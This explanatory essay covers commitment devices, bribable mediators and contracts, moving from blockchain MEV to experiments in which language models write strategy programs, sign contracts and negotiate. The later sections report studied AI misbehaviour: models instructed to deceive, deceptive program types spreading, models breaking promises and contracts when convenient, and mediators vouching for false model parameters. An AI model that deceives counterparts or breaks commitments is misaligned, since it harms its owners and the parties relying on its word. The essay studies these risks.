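All three users gain at the block producer's expense. The same attack works on the tips in Ethereum's current fee system if the users' values are close enough. In practice, users don't know these values exactly, and deploying contracts costs money. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest putting the contracts on a cheaper blockchain, where the block producers who stand to lose also couldn't control them. The fillers on UniswapX could use similar contracts to agree to wait for a lower price.

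### When conditional contracts are safe

Gudmundsson and Hougaard reach a much more encouraging conclusion for some games. In a weakest-link game, the smallest investment determines what everyone receives. Suppose three people can each invest between 0 and 10, and each gets back twice the smallest investment. If all invest 10, each gains 10. But a person who invests 10 while someone else invests nothing loses 10. In many experiments, fear of this kind of loss has kept groups from the best outcome.

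Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend committing to match the smallest investment among the others. A player who does this can't lose money, and if all three do it, investing 10 is an equilibrium. When the multiplier is only slightly above 1, no other commitment does better against players who never promise to invest less when others invest more.

This result doesn't contradict Landis and Schwartzbach. In a weakest-link game, every player's favourite outcome is for all to invest 10, so nobody gains from a threat. Landis and Schwartzbach note that a game is resilient if its ordinary equilibrium is every player's favourite outcome.

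The assumptions matter more in public-good games, where each person would like the others to pay. In the earlier example, every unit invested pays 0.5 to each of three people, and they gain 5 each if all invest 10. Suppose one of them can deploy first, with a contract that invests 1 if the other two deploy contracts investing 10 each, and nothing otherwise. If they do, the first person gains 9.5 and the others gain 0.5 each. The other two still comply, because they can't profit from the project on their own.

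Gudmundsson and Hougaard's model excludes this attack because nobody commits first, and a commitment can respond to other people's investments but not to their contracts. If the other two have already committed to matching the average, rounded down, someone who invests 1 lowers their investments to 1 as well and gains at most 0.5.

Commitments that respond only to actions can still be threats, though. Ana's refusal to sell for less than $999, for example, responds only to what Ben pays. The recommended commitments avoid this problem because the players are symmetric, agree that higher joint investment is better, and promise never to invest less when others invest more. Ana and Ben disagree about which price is best.

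### The trusted mediator in cooperative AI

Sun and colleagues argue that research on cooperative AI often assumes that a trusted mediator makes commitments credible. For example, some training methods need access to the other agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An owner who wants to keep the parameters secret could ask a mediator to vouch for them. But the mediator could take a bribe to vouch for false parameters, and no single agent could prove it. Sun and colleagues see MEV as evidence that mediators of commitments do exploit their position.

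They illustrate the problem with two cars at a crossing. Each can go fast, go cautiously or stop.

| Payoffs (first car, second car) | Second car stops | Second car goes cautiously | Second car goes fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car stops | 4, 4 | 2, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First car goes cautiously | 6, 2 | 2.1, 2.1 | 1, 3 |
| First car goes fast | 7, 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A traffic light tells one of two cars, each equally likely to be chosen, to stop. It tells the other to go fast two thirds of the time and cautiously the rest. If both drivers obey, each gets an average payoff of 4.33, while a driver who decided in advance to always go fast would average only 4. But a driver who sees "caution" knows that the other car will stop and can get 7 instead of 6 by going fast, so the scheme works only if something binds the drivers to obey the light.

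The operator of the light can also cheat. A driver who bribes it to show "fast" to them and "stop" to the other car gets 7, so a bribe of about 2 leaves both the driver and the operator better off. The other driver gets 2 and can't tell, since this signal comes up a third of the time anyway. (A long run of such signals would look suspicious. Five in a row happen by chance about once in 243 tries.)

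Sun and colleagues consider making drivers forfeit a deposit if they disobey, or letting the cars inspect each other's programs. Inspection leaves a loophole, because a car that misreads "caution" as "fast" does better than one that reads it correctly, even though its commitment is unchanged.

Blockchains support this argument only in part. Block builders can profit from their position, but most of what Titan received from the $50 million Aave swap came from a bot bidding for its place in the block, which didn't require anyone to break a promise. The evidence that mediators cheat is much weaker. The estimates of what builders could gain by copying trades describe potential gains rather than actual theft, and in the 2023 relay incident the proposer deceived the trusted intermediary.

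The Aave swap fits their point about inputs better, because the contract correctly enforced a minimum that came from a terrible quote.

Checking that an AI agent runs a particular model is also harder than checking that a trader received a minimum amount. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that cryptographic proofs could provide this check for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made the models 10 to 20 times slower to run.

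### Language models that read each other's code

Language models can now write the programs that the theory describes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time without the strategies' names, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

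Copies of another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while running, and each copy saw the opponent's previous program before writing a new version. Some copies had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to what the opponent does. That resembles how deployed orders respond to results rather than to other orders. But each match lasted ten rounds, so the programs could learn from earlier rounds, which Tennenholtz's players can't do because they play only one.

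Visible code didn't guarantee honesty either. In a simulation where successful types became more common, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both.

### Language models that sign contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. Six language models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-good game. In the mediator version, each player proposed a rule for the mediator to follow. In the contract version, each player proposed a set of payments that depended on the players' actions. A vote then selected one proposal, but players could still decline to use the mediator or sign the contract.

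The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the players achieved. In the last column, models that earned more had become more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23% to 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, nearly all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. Contracts produced the most cooperation at first, but the gains were uneven. On the same scale, one version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

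The form of the contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026), two copies of the same model crossed a board of coloured squares. To enter a square, a player had to give up a chip of the right colour, which often only the other player had. The players could promise to give up chips for each other's moves, but they broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

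In some games, the players could also negotiate a binding contract before they started. When each needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract that a program carried out automatically, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language that another model interpreted at every turn.

The written contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but usually neither kind covered enough, so the players had to keep trading. Players with written contracts proposed half as many further deals, and when they turned one down, they more often gave the contract as the reason. An incomplete contract can therefore do harm if the players treat it as complete.

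Bargaining power also affected the deals. On boards where one player could finish alone, that player gained an average of 7.4 points from contracts about sharing points when it made a take-it-or-leave-it demand, like the one in Ana's $999 contract. When the contracts covered squares instead of points, the deals were more balanced, and the weaker player scored 68% more than without a contract. These results are preliminary because five of the six models played each board only once under each set of rules, and always against themselves.

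*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that models often broke contracts when doing so was possible and convenient, and that they negotiated worse deals than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions. It concludes that contracts between AI agents will need real enforcement.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a strict way to enforce a contract signed by two parties. The agent doing the work can act only through a checkpoint, which requires a proof before each tool use that the contract will still hold. If the proof fails, the checkpoint blocks the action and returns the reason so that the agent can try again. As with CoW Protocol's settlement contract, the parties have to trust the check but not the agent. The proofs rely on a model of what each tool does, so the guarantee may not hold if that model is wrong.

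The experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, Tewolde and colleagues, and Wyse and colleagues all used small games played for points. They provide no evidence about AI agents that commit their owners' money by signing trading intents or spending mandates (signed limits on what an agent may buy and for how much). Solvers and searchers trade automatically for real money, but their record is little evidence of how language models that negotiate their own terms would behave. A mandate would protect an agent's owner as a limit price protects Ana, as long as somebody chose the limit sensibly. An agent that copied its limit from a bad quote could repeat the $50 million swap.
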